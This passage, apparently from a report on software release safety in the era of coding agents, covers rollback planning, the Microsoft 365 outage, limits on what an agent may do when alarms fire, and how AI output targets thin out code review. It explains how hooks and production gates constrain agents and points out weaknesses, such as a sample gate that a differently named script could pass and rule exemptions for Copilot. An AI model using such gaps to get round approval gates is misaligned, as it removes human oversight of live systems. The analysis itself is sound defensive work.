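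The online shop takes 20 payments a second, so a 1 percent release handles 720 an hour. If the bank's reply is lost for one payment in a thousand, the first hour has only about an even chance of including such a payment. The team also has to recognise the fault when it appears. When faulty retry code charges that customer twice, both charges succeed. The monitor records a completed sale where the old code would have recorded an error, so the new version looks better than the old one.

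CloudKitchens has had a similar problem. Some of its releases changed a data format so that older software couldn't read it, and the new version showed fewer errors because only it could read the new format. The company now also follows its most important operations from end to end. The shop could do the same by comparing the number of charges at the bank with the number of orders.

Waiting longer doesn't help if the conditions that trigger a fault never occur during the wait. Microsoft 365 had such an outage on November 12, 2026. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a latent Windows defect in the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, the company's email service. The defect came with a fix that Microsoft began releasing in July. Charles Lamanna, the executive responsible, said the update "went through safe deployment" over several weeks without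 signs of trouble, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The update then ran worldwide for more than three months. Load tests missed the defect because they mostly used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores.

Three things then coincided: about 14 percent of the gateway capacity was out of service, traffic from Microsoft's Teams chat service had moved onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft's report attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance, whereas Lamanna had earlier blamed an unrelated issue the day before. Microsoft says the system could normally have handled all three together. Because of the defect, servers stopped responding, and their traffic moved to the remaining servers, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80 percent were unresponsive.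 If traffic spreads evenly, a fifth of the servers have to carry five times their usual load.

iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* quotes Lamanna as saying that the company's normal rollback and feature switches couldn't quickly reverse a defect from several months earlier. Engineers had to build a new update that restored the old code. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), they then had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and put it back. Servers that came back were immediately overloaded with waiting traffic. The first successful reversal, on part of the system, came 15 hours after the outage began, and email was down for a total of 23 hours and 50 minutes.

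Microsoft said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI" (International Business Times, *Microsoft Outage Explained*, 2026). A longer staged release in the summer probably wouldn't have caught the defect, but a load test on the newest machines with some capacity switched off might have. Microsoft now plans to divide its gateways into smaller zones so that the next hidden defect does less damage (Windows Central, *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, 2026).

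### What a rollback can't undo

Microsoft eventually delivered the delayed email, but hospitals in Britain had already cancelled some operations. A rollback restores only the software, so reversibility matters when a team sorts changes by risk.

Deleted data can be restored only from a copy. A backup can be relied on only if someone has tested it by restoring it and checking the result, and it should be stored where neither the release nor the agent's account can delete it. When Grigorev's course platform lost its database, its automatic backups disappeared too. Even a good backup lacks data written after it was made, so one from midnight doesn't include the orders customers placed that morning.

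Delayed deletion gives a team time to notice a mistake. For example, a shop removing accounts unused for three years could disable them first and erase them 30 days later. If an AI agent had reversed the date comparison and selected the active accounts, thousands of customers would complain that they couldn't log in, and the shop could restore the accounts that day. The shop has to keep the delay within any legal deadline for erasing personal data.

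Rolling back a change doesn't reverse payments that have already gone out. A shop can only ask for the money back or refund it, and it needs a record of which software version handled each payment so that it can find the affected customers without waiting for complaints. Leaked secrets are harder to deal with. If a change writes a database password into a log that many people can read, rolling back stops further copies, but the team still has to replace the password because someone may have read it. A customer's leaked home address can't be replaced. Physical effects may also be permanent, so a hospital pump needs a dose limit that faulty software can't override.

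Changes to a database's structure cause a different problem, because the old software may be unable to read what the new version has written. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes how to make such changes in two steps. Suppose a group of servers stores data as XML and the team wants to switch to JSON. In the first release, every server can read both formats but still writes XML. The team deploys a second release, which writes JSON, only after the first is running on every server. If the second release fails, the team returns to the first, which can read everything written in the meantime.

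Separating the steps also prevents problems during a staged release, when old and new versions run side by side. In another AWS example, servers signal to each other every five seconds to show that they are working, and the team wants to change the interval to ten. If some servers switch first, those still expecting a signal every five seconds may treat them as failed. So the team first sets every server to wait ten seconds for a signal, then changes how often they send one.

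An agent that receives a one-line request for a new data format may make the whole change at once, because the finished code looks simpler that way. A reviewer should ask for the change to be split into two releases. The team should delete the old data and the code that reads it only after both releases, in a separate change, because it can't roll back once either is gone.

### What a rollback plan has to state

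Reviewers should see the rollback plan before they approve a change. "Revert the PR if there are problems" isn't enough for a critical system, because it doesn't define a problem or explain what to do about its effects. A plan for the retry code might look like this, with illustrative figures:

| What the plan states | Retry code |
|---|---|
| How to reverse the change | Turn off the retry switch. If that fails, return the payment service to the previous version, which the plan names. |
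| What triggers a reversal | Any order with two charges, or a failure rate half a percentage point above the old version's for five minutes |
| Who may start it | The monitoring software or the engineer on call, without further approval |
| How long it takes | Two minutes for the switch and 15 for the full rollback, as measured in a rehearsal |
| What it leaves behind | Double charges, which the payments team finds by comparing the bank's records with the shop's orders, then refunds |
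| When the plan expires | When a later release changes how the shop stores purchase numbers |

The expiry condition matters because later changes can build on this one. In the Microsoft outage, ordinary rollback had stopped being quick long before anyone needed it. The time estimate should also include any gradual return to normal traffic. After an Azure cloud outage in October 2025, Microsoft restored the last working configuration in phases to avoid overloading machines as they restarted, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*.

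An agent can draft a rollback plan quickly, but if it also wrote the code, the plan may repeat any misunderstanding in the code. For example, an agent that overlooked the risk of double charges won't plan any refunds. CrowdStrike's automatic check failed in a similar way. The faulty definition assumed that the software would supply 21 pieces of information, and the check approved the update because it made the same assumption. A plan may also rely on a backup that nobody has made, or on a command that the engineer on call doesn't have permission to run.

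Reading the rollback plan may not reveal these faults, so somebody has to carry it out. In a test copy of the payment service, the team can release the retry code and process simulated payments, including a few where the bank takes the money but its reply is lost. An engineer then follows the plan exactly as written. Afterwards, the old version should be able to read every record the new one wrote, and the charges should match the orders. An independent reviewer, not the agent, should choose the test cases.

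This would be too much work for every change. For a new button label, the team can rely on a standard rollback that it rehearses regularly, and the plan can be one line.

### What an agent may do when an alarm goes off

An agent might also help monitor a release once it is live. Anthropic recommends that ordinary software, not an AI model, decide whether something is wrong. A script calculates the average and standard deviation (how far readings usually fall from the average) of a measure such as the share of failed requests, over a period such as the past 30 days. The number of standard deviations between a new reading and the average determines what the agent, Claude, may do.

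Suppose the shop's failure rate averages 0.50 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points:

| Departure from the average | Failure rate | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 0.55% | The script records it |
| Two | 0.60% | Claude investigates but can't change anything |
| Three | 0.65% | Claude may open a PR or start a procedure that people approved in advance, such as a rollback |

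The script sets the level, so the agent can't gain more power by convincing itself that a problem is serious enough. The limits are in a version-controlled file, so changes to them can go through review. Claude still can't deploy its own repair to the live system, because its PR needs the usual approval and a new release has to pass the production gate. A rollback is safer to approve in advance because it returns the system to a version that people have already used.

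The team has to choose the measure carefully. In the earlier example, a 1 percent release with a 5 percent fault raised the overall failure rate by 0.05 percentage points. That increase is one standard deviation here, so the script would only record it. If the script measured the new version separately, it would detect a failure rate of about 5.5 percent and could trigger a rollback at once.

False alarms are another difficulty. If the readings follow a bell curve, about 2.3 percent will be at least two standard deviations above the average by chance, and 0.13 percent at least three. One reading a minute would then produce about 33 false alarms a day at the second level or above, including two at the third. One reading an hour would produce about one false alarm a month at the third level. Real failure rates often have more extreme readings than a bell curve predicts, so a team should first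 test the limits on past data. Anthropic also suggests adding rules that detect slow drift, such as many readings in a row on the same side of the average, but each extra rule can cause more false alarms.

A needless rollback usually does little harm, but it can do serious damage if the old version can't read the new version's data. The shop should let the agent start a rollback only for releases whose rollback plan has passed its test. In Anthropic's example, the agent rolls back only if there was a recent release. Microsoft's outage wouldn't have met that condition because the faulty change was four months old. An agent on call that day could have looked for the defect and proposed a fix, but engineers would still have had to decide whether to install it on thousands of impaired servers.

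## How productivity targets weaken review

Many companies now have an AI mandate, an expectation from management that staff use AI tools or reach an output target with them. A mandate can unintentionally weaken review, because reviewing a change, rehearsing a rollback and learning how a payment reaches the bank all take time that an engineer could spend producing more changes.

### How a lower standard becomes normal

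Suppose the online shop's payments team merges 40 changes a week, and its reviewers spend half an hour on each, or 20 hours in all. Managers ask the team to merge 80. Coding agents make it easy to write the extra 40, but the reviewers still have only 20 hours. If they keep reading at the same pace, the queue grows by 40 changes a week. After a month, 160 changes are waiting, and a new one waits four weeks for review.

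Managers see the delay when the team misses its target, and authors know whose approval they are waiting for. The benefit of careful review is harder to see because it consists of faults that never happened. So the reviewers cut their time on each change to 15 minutes, and the queue stops growing.

At first, the shorter reviews cause no visible problems. Suppose one change in 500 has a serious fault that a half-hour review would catch and a 15-minute review would miss. At 80 changes a week, there is a better than even chance that the first four weeks pass without such a fault, and one that gets through may go unnoticed for months. By then, everyone expects a review to take 15 minutes. New engineers learn the habit from their colleagues, and reviewers who want half an hour seem slow by comparison.

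In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen modelled an organisation as working within financial, workload and safety limits. Beyond the financial limit it goes broke, beyond the workload limit its staff have more work than they will accept, and beyond the safety limit it has accidents. Managers cut costs to stay within the financial limit, and staff find easier ways to do the job to stay within the workload limit. Both habits move the work towards accidents. People notice financial and workload pressures every day, but they may not know where the safety limit is until they cross it.

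Rasmussen also argued that layers of protection can hide the movement. When one layer weakens, the others still work, so nobody sees an effect, and under pressure to save money each layer tends to decay. At the shop, tests, staged release and rollback would contain many of the faults that hurried reviewers miss, so the team gets little warning that its reviews have stopped working.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how engineers came to accept damage to seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, a process she called the normalization of deviance. The seals were rubber rings in the rockets' joints, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage them. Engineers found damage after a flight in 1981, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. Later shuttles returned safely with similar damage, and each safe return made it seem more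 normal and less like a warning. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and seven people died.

Vaughan concluded that managers had not knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. People at NASA and its contractor mostly followed procedure, and each decision looked reasonable in light of the one before. Code review that had drifted in the same way would also look compliant, because every change would have been approved. A skimmed review leaves no mark on the code, whereas NASA's engineers could examine damaged O-rings after a flight.

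Shorter reviews are sometimes appropriate. If reviewers had been spending half an hour on button labels, cutting that to five minutes would be an improvement. But the payments team should worry that it shortened its reviews to keep up with the queue, and that nobody checked what the shorter reviews were missing.

### What companies ask for, and why

Amazon wants more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week, according to The Decoder. *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (Bansal, 2026) draws on accounts from more than half a dozen current and former employees. They said managers have a dashboard that shows which AI tools their staff use and how often, and that promotion documents now include a question about how the candidate has used AI. One developer said management's message was that "speed is the number one priority". Another described a colleague who credited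 an AI agent with saving a week on a feature, although reviewers had left dozens of comments about basic problems in its code.

Amazon told Bansal that it doesn't mandate AI tools or instruct managers to consider AI use in evaluations. Amazon's statement and the employees' accounts may both be accurate, since one engineer said every team treats the numbers differently. The employees were anonymous and few, and some had recently lost their jobs, so their accounts can't show how common these experiences are.

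Until May 2026, Amazon also ranked employees by their AI activity on an internal leaderboard. Some employees ran agents on pointless tasks to raise their rank. One told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough. Amazon said it closed the leaderboard because the ranking had achieved its aim of encouraging people to use the tools. Dave Treadwell, the executive behind the 90-day code safety reset, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

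Amazon now tracks what it calls normalized deployments, which the Miami Herald describes as a measure of AI-assisted code that ships. This measure is closer to useful work than AI usage is. However, it may put more pressure on reviewers, because employees can increase their AI usage alone but normally need someone's approval to ship code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites Shopify and Coinbase as examples of companies that mandate AI use. Shopify, an e-commerce company, called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and its chief executive told staff to show that AI couldn't do a job before asking to hire someone for it. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools.

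Managers have several reasons for setting productivity targets. Amazon says that tracking adoption helps it support employees in innovating and serving customers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'*. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wants to get more done with "scrappier teams" and has warned staff about hungry competitors. Nolan reports that executives elsewhere have heard engineers at AI labs describe enormous gains and fear missing out. Output is also easy to count. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, told Nolan that companies can easily measure a rise in throughput but not what happens afterwards.

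There is a reasonable case for pushing employees to start using AI, because learning a new tool is a nuisance and a busy team left to itself may never find out what the tool can do. The economist Alex Imas told Bansal that encouragement and training from management are among the best predictors of whether employees adopt AI and feel more productive with it.

### A company that set out to double its output

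He et al. studied a productivity mandate at a mid-sized software company, using internal records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (PRs) from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer emailed the engineering staff a goal of doubling their productivity through AI within 12 months, measured by merged PRs per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use.

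To separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed after the email, the researchers used the fact that developers started using AI in different months. They measured how each developer's output changed after starting, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 PRs a month to 26, a rise of 30 percent, while those colleagues' output rises by 15 percent. Since 1.30 ÷ 1.15 is about 1.13, the increase credited to AI is about 13 percent.

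This assumes that, without AI, the developer's output would have changed in line with their colleagues'. Output was flat in the months before people started using AI, which supports the assumption. But developers chose when to start, and some may have changed other habits at the same time.

In He and colleagues' preferred model, output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 46 percent above the starting level at April 2026 usage. Two stricter methods gave average increases of about 14 and 18 percent, with considerable uncertainty, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The company as a whole reached its target in the tenth month, partly because output was rising for everyone.

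The typical PR got longer, so developers don't seem to have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in PRs. The company's total number of PRs rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many PRs to read.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
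|---|---|---|
| PRs per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines in the median PR | 35 | 61 |
| PRs that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| PRs with a reviewer's written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| PRs that people approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| PRs that an AI reviewer examined | About 19% | About 84% |

Reviewers still approved about half of all PRs without comment, but there were so many more PRs that each reviewer gave roughly twice as many of these approvals. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three PRs a month. These figures don't prove that reviewers were skimming, since someone who approves without comment may have read every line. But reviewers probably read each change less carefully once their load had doubled.

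The delay records fit the queue at the online shop quite well. In 2025, as pull requests (PRs) piled up, the slowest tenth took longer and longer to get from first commit to merge. The threshold for that group peaked near 66 hours, then fell in 2026. But among PRs that received a written comment from a person, it was still around 73 hours, compared with about 63 before the increase. The company had shortened the wait by sending fewer changes through that kind of review. Late in the period, it also began letting an AI reviewer approve some PRs automatically.

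The fall in scrutiny seems to have affected review as a whole, rather than AI-written PRs in particular. After adjusting for size, AI-written PRs received about 9 percent more human comments than other PRs by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge. They were about as likely as the other PRs to get a human review at all.

The study can't separate the effect of the target from the effect of the tools. Everyone received the email on the same day, so there was no comparison group without a target. Output barely changed when the email went out, although many developers took up AI in the months that followed. The extra code from AI tools might have overwhelmed the reviewers even if the chief technology officer had never set a target. The company was also unusually keen on AI and had many new repositories, where output rose most.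 In repositories created before 2022, adoption raised output by about 12 percent, which wasn't statistically significant. Reviewers of an old payment system might therefore face less pressure than the averages suggest.

### Why reverts and later fixes stayed flat

He and colleagues found that the share of PRs that were reverts, meaning that they undid an earlier change, fell slightly across the company and didn't rise for individual developers after they started using AI. If lighter review had let many more faults through, that share should have risen.

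The researchers also found that in the week after merging an AI-written PR, an author was about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging a PR that was not AI-written. The author was also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature. Authors were busier after merging AI-written PRs, but they did not spend a noticeably larger share of their effort on fixes.

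These results deserve as much weight as the fall in scrutiny, because they count against the simple view that less human reading soon produces more broken software. The missing comments may mostly have been about things other than defects, which accounted for only 14 percent of review comments at Microsoft. AI reviewers may also have caught much of what people used to catch. If so, the company gave up a lot of reading that had been preventing few ordinary faults, though it may still have lost some of the shared knowledge that review is meant to spread.

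The repair measure counts only fixes by the same author in the same repository within 14 days, so it misses fixes by colleagues and faults that take three months to appear. The researchers had no incident records, so a revert that fixes a misspelled label counts the same as one that ends an outage. The measures also don't show whether the code has become harder to change.

Bug-fix PRs also grew faster than PRs in general. The researchers estimated that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied a developer's bug fixes by 2.6 and all PRs by 1.8. Developers may have been clearing old bugs or repairing new ones. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they didn't have the company's issue tracker and because AI tools write titles that make fixes easier to identify.

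The number of reverts can rise even when the revert rate is steady. By the same estimate, AI use at that level multiplied each developer's reverts by 1.4.

Rare disasters are the hardest to detect in data like this. Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes a month, and the share with a reviewer's written comment falls from 39 to 21 percent, or 1,800 fewer such reviews each month. If one change in 5,000 contains a disastrous fault, and the lost reviews would have caught 40 percent of the faults in those 1,800 changes, the company suffers one extra disaster about every seven months. One more revert in seven months wouldn't noticeably change the revert rate, even though in a critical system that single fault could matter more than all the others.

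### Higher expectations and less time

For *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025) interviewed 54 developers at a large multinational software company, pairing a frequent AI user with an infrequent one from the same team. Many said managers expected more from them because they had AI tools. Tighter deadlines then left them no time to learn to use the tools well, so they went back to the methods they already knew. The researchers call this the "productivity pressure paradox", in which pressure for quick gains takes away the time people need to achieve them.

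Miller and colleagues studied how people learn AI tools, and their interviews don't show that anyone reviewed code less carefully. But the two problems may have a common cause, since learning and reviewing both take time now and bring benefits later, which makes them easy to postpone when a deadline is close. Data from He and colleagues support this explanation for learning, since most of the gain came only after months of use.

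*At What Cost?* (2026) notes that some organisations demand more from developers while reducing headcount, which leaves fewer people to share the reviewing. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a participant resented spending more time reviewing a colleague's document than the colleague had spent producing it. Careful review also needs focused, uninterrupted time, which fell by 9 percent after people adopted AI, according to an ActivTrak analysis of 164,000 workers described in Fortune (2026).

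*State of AI-assisted Software Development* (Google, 2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by Google's DORA programme, compared people with similar traits, working environments and processes. Those who had adopted AI more fully reported faster software delivery and better code, but also more instability, which covers failed changes and unplanned repairs. DORA found no sign that AI adoption reduced the harm instability does to products or staff when it tested the argument that fast teams can simply fix their faults quickly.

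The link with faster delivery was new, since DORA's 2024 survey had associated AI adoption with slower delivery. The link with instability had already appeared in 2024, when, according to Farrag, a 25 percent rise in adoption went with an estimated 7.2 percent fall in stability. DORA's Nathen Harvey told TechTarget (2025) that he wasn't surprised to see speed improve first, because there is always pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

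DORA's interviews offer some support for that. Google quotes a developer whose stakeholders now expected more work sooner and whose leaders had set a hard deadline. But the survey was taken at a single point in time and relied on self-reports. Teams with unstable software might be turning to AI for help, and DORA's measure of adoption includes how much a person trusts AI output, so it partly compares people who trust AI with sceptics. The survey also doesn't compare companies with and without output targets.

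In June 2026, DORA warned companies against using token consumption, the amount of text a model processes, as a measure of performance. Its next annual report was still to come in early September, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-generierter Code verschiebt den Aufwand vom Schreiben zum Prüfen*. In May, DORA had published a report on the return on investment from AI, which DevOps Paradox's *DOP 365* (2026) summarises as a warning that AI multiplies the problems of organisations without mature platforms, clear workflows and strong reviews. The report also forecasts a dip in productivity for the first one to three months, which could conflict with a manager's promise of results by the end of the quarter.

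### What developers and their tools report

Pressure to use AI is common well beyond Amazon. Atlassian, which sells software for managing teams' work, surveyed 1,155 individual staff and 405 technology leaders in 2026. According to IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian*, 60 percent of developers said their organisation treats AI use as a sign of productivity, and 41 percent said they sometimes use AI more than necessary because they feel others expect it. Only 42 percent of leaders thought they had the right measures to tell real gains from activity.

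Surveys also suggest that a lot of code goes live without a proper check. According to Undo's survey, about a third of AI-generated code goes live before engineers fully understand it, and many of Newman and colleagues' respondents said reviews had become less thorough. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* that teams surveyed by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, also described pressure on reviews.

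Harness (2026), which sells software for releasing code, surveyed 700 engineers and technical managers. Of those who use AI coding tools several times a day, 69 percent said their teams have deployment problems at least frequently when AI-generated code is involved. About 45 percent of these users deploy at least daily, compared with 15 percent of weekly users, so they would have more problems even if each release were equally safe. Releasing more often does not explain as easily why they took longer to recover from an incident, an average of 7.6 hours compared with 6.3 hours for weekly users. And 96 percent said release work took up evenings or weekends several times a month, when it is harder to review code well.

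Records from automated tests are more encouraging. According to Thoughtworks, CircleCI, which sells CI services, found early in 2026 that only 70.8 percent of test runs on main branches (the shared code) succeeded, the lowest share in five years. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), published in CircleCI's newsletter, reports that by August the rate had recovered and teams were repairing failures sooner. Most teams still weren't shipping faster, because reviewing and integrating changes hadn't become nearly as easy as starting them. Teams can evidently adapt their automated checks within months, but test records can't show whether the people approving the changes were reading them more carefully.

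### What would show that pressure caused a failure

The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment in which a company gave an output target to randomly chosen teams but not to others with the same AI tools. The company would record how long reviewers spent on each change and count serious incidents in both groups, per change and per month. If the teams with a target had shorter reviews and more incidents, pressure from the target would be the likely cause.

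Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose that serious incidents normally follow one change in 1,000, and that the target doubles that rate. Each group would need roughly 23,500 changes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and more if teams vary a lot. If incidents normally follow one change in 100,000, each group would need about 2.35 million. The company that He and colleagues studied produced fewer than 200,000 PRs in 28 months. The researchers note that outsiders rarely have access to even a documented mandate with years of records.

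To attribute a single outage to a productivity target, investigators would need to show that the target left the reviewer short of time, that the reviewer therefore gave the change less attention, and that a fuller review would probably have caught the fault. Messages from managers and the reviewer's workload that week could help establish the first. The second is difficult to show because a pull request records when someone approved it but not how long they spent reading it. Investigators could test the third by mixing the faulty change in with others and giving them to similar engineers, some with 15 minutes for each change and some with an hour. If both groups missed the fault, more time wouldn't have helped.

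The public accounts of Amazon's outages don't come close to showing that productivity targets weakened review. An Amazon engineer told Bansal that pushing people to use AI for everything would lead to more errors of that kind, which is a plausible prediction. Amazon says an engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool in one incident. It hasn't said whether the engineer was in a hurry, or would have asked a colleague instead if nobody had been tracking AI use. The reported cause of the largest loss of orders was a change that bypassed the formal process, and people bypassed formal processes long before AI mandates.

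Better records may not settle the matter either. After the Challenger disaster, a presidential commission questioned the people involved and cited the strain of NASA's accelerating flight schedule. Ten years later, Vaughan drew on thousands of pages of documents and testimony. She agreed that the schedule mattered but argued that its effect was gradual and came through what engineers and managers had come to regard as normal. On her account, investigators who looked only for an order to cut corners would have missed most of what went wrong.

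## Practices that protect review from delivery pressure

A company may never prove that an output target weakened its reviews, so it has to protect those reviews before anything goes wrong. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 41 percent of respondents felt pressure to review faster at least half the time.

The evidence for protective practices is uneven. Developers who review AI-written code have reported on whether smaller changes and more reviewing time help. Software vendors have built enforced rules for coding agents, but their documentation contains no measurements of whether fewer faults get through. The other practices come from other fields or earlier software work. The right to refuse a change is modelled on practice at oil rigs and other dangerous workplaces. Error budgets, which halt releases when a service becomes too unreliable, were developed at Google before coding agents existed,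 and emergency procedures and rollback drills are older still.

### Rules that nobody on the project can waive

"A second engineer must read payment changes" is a norm if people follow it by agreement, and an enforced rule if the software blocks merging without that engineer's approval. Norms are easy to set up and flexible, but a team in a hurry can easily break them. A written AI policy is only a norm unless a software setting enforces it. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub, which found AI policies in 118. Of those policies, 74 percent required human involvement.

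Anthropic makes the same distinction for agents. Written instructions are advice, but a hook, a script that runs before the agent acts, can block the action. Anthropic advises companies to put essential hooks in settings that the platform or IT team controls and engineers can't switch off. The manager responsible for the delivery date shouldn't control those settings either. At the online shop, a separate security team could hold them and require two people to change them. The chief executive could still order that team to relax a rule, but that would leave a record.

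How well a hook protects review depends on its condition. Anthropic's sample production gate blocks any command containing the words "deploy" and "production" unless somebody has filled in an approval field. It would let through a script called ship.sh that runs the same deployment, and it accepts any text as approval, so a critical system still needs its own check for an approval record.

Exceptions, such as the one GitHub gives administrators by default, also weaken enforced rules. Xygeni's *Ineffective GitHub ruleset* warns that a set of rules left in trial mode can look active while enforcing nothing. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) introduced an exemption that silently skips the rules, meant for trusted automation that makes many changes.

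Agents can get exceptions too. Copilot can't sign its commits, for example, so repositories that require signatures used to block it. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) describes how administrators can exempt it from chosen sets of rules. If the signature and approval rules are in the same set, the exemption could cover both, so they should be in separate sets.

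These exceptions exist because strict rules can disrupt delivery. Microsoft's *Create and manage repository rulesets* notes that such rules can slow releases and complicate emergency fixes. GitHub normally requires a person to approve each run of automated checks on Copilot's work, because the checks may have access to secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators skip this approval because it delays test results.

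### Smaller changes, shorter queues and time to read

Newman and colleagues asked developers which practices they had used or seen, and which two of those had helped most:

| Practice | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change first | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
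| Block changes over a set size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |

Size limits are uncommon, but about six in ten people familiar with them ranked them among the two most helpful practices. About a third of those familiar with adding people or hours ranked that in their top two. Newman and colleagues caution that reported helpfulness doesn't prove a practice works.

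A limit on the number of open changes controls how long each one waits:

average wait = open changes ÷ changes reviewed per week.

The shop's payments team can review 40 changes a week, so if it allows only 20 open PRs, the average wait is half a week. Without a limit, the queue in the earlier example reached 160 changes and a four-week wait. Anthropic suggests that an engineer start with two or three agent sessions at once and add more only while review keeps up, and a cap on open PRs would enforce that.

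A cap on changes awaiting review leaves agents idle while requests pile up in the chat channel. People can evade the cap by holding back finished branches or submitting an agent's work under their own names, so it should cover people's changes as well as agents'. They can also get around a size limit by splitting one large change into ten pieces that make sense only together. Someone should then review the plan for all ten before reading the first.

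Smaller changes still take time to read, and managers often leave that time out of their plans. One developer told Newman and colleagues that leaders assume AI can do a job in 40 minutes, and that reviewing "is not factored into anything". If the payments team of eight wants to merge 80 changes a week and each takes half an hour to review, every member needs five hours a week. The manager has to set those hours aside before promising what the team will build. Otherwise the team will lose them to meetings and deadlines, as Fagan saw happen with inspections in the 1970s.

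AI reviewers don't seem to remove the need for this time. Eighty-two percent of Newman and colleagues' respondents had used AI for review, but none of the study's measures of AI use was associated with less difficulty keeping up. The tools may still help, because people with the longest queues have the most reason to adopt them, which could hide a benefit.

Performance ratings can undo these protections. Another interviewee mentioned needing to merge three PRs a week. An engineer with that target falls behind by spending an afternoon on a colleague's change, even if the time was reserved for review. Rewarding the number of reviews instead would encourage quick approvals.

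### The right to refuse a change

One reviewer told Newman and colleagues that some authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". Reviewers under that pressure must be able to refuse approval without being punished.

Dangerous industries have a similar right called stop-work authority. U.S. offshore drilling rules (eCFR) require companies to let anyone stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. People told to stop must do so immediately. Work resumes only when a designated person decides the danger has passed, and the company must record that decision in writing. In the shop's version, any engineer could put a hold on a payment change, and only the owner of the payment path could lift it, with a written reason.

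Workers may not use a stop-work policy even when they have one. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* describes a consulting firm's poll of 2,600 workers in 14 countries. Nearly all had a stop-work policy, but more than 60 percent said they wouldn't step in if they saw something unsafe. They feared punishment or being shunned, and some knew another department would have to speed up to make up the lost production.

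Fear was also common on the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in 2010. In a review of the rig's safety culture shortly before the explosion, only 46.3 percent of participants felt they could report a risky situation they had caused without fear of reprisal, according to the National Academies' *Barriers to Effective Worker Empowerment* (2018).

In *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) report on three months that one of them spent at a water utility, riding along with six repair crews. The crews often stopped a job, usually by handing it to another crew, and saw this as finding the best way to get it done. They seldom stopped because of a written procedure, since the next crew would face the same requirement. The researchers suggest giving workers alternatives they can arrange themselves for finishing a job.

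This is one utility, and mending pipes is unlike reading code, but it suggests reviewers will object more readily if they have an alternative to a flat refusal. They could pass the retry to someone who knows the bank's system, or ask the author to split it. The handover mustn't become a search for a more agreeable reviewer, so the first reviewer's objection should stay on the PR until someone answers it.

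Refusing a change is also less disruptive in software than stopping work on a rig, because the old version usually keeps running. A mistaken refusal still delays useful work, and one very cautious reviewer could hold up a whole team, so the owner should have to rule on each refusal within a working day.

### Error budgets

An error budget is the amount of failure a team agrees to tolerate over a set period. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a template published by Google, describes a service that aims to answer 99.9 percent of requests successfully. If the service receives a million requests in four weeks, its budget is 1,000 errors. When it exceeds the budget, the team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service is back within its target. If people disagree about the calculation, the chief technology officer decides.

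The shop takes 20 payments a second, or about 48 million in four weeks. The same target would allow about 48,000 of them to fail, and a complete outage would cause that many failures in 40 minutes.

Google's *Embracing Risk* argues that an error budget gives developers their own reason to be careful. When little is left, they will ask for more testing or slower releases because they don't want their next launch stopped. The decision then depends more on a measurement both sides accepted in advance than on who argues better. Google adds that this works only if its reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch. An error budget sets the terms of a slowdown before outages occur, whereas Amazon announced its 90-day reset after its outages.

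The error budget covers only the failures that the monitoring software counts, so the shop would need to count double charges separately and allow far fewer of them. It also registers faults only after they have affected customers. Reviewers could skim changes for months without using up the budget, then miss one disastrous fault.

Google Cloud (2018) acknowledges that if an outage uses up a month's error budget in one day, a freeze could stop releases for a month, which may be unacceptable. It recommends at least slowing releases drastically. Teams can also avoid a freeze by loosening the target or calling ordinary work urgent. If they save up changes during a freeze, the large release that follows is more likely to contain a fault.

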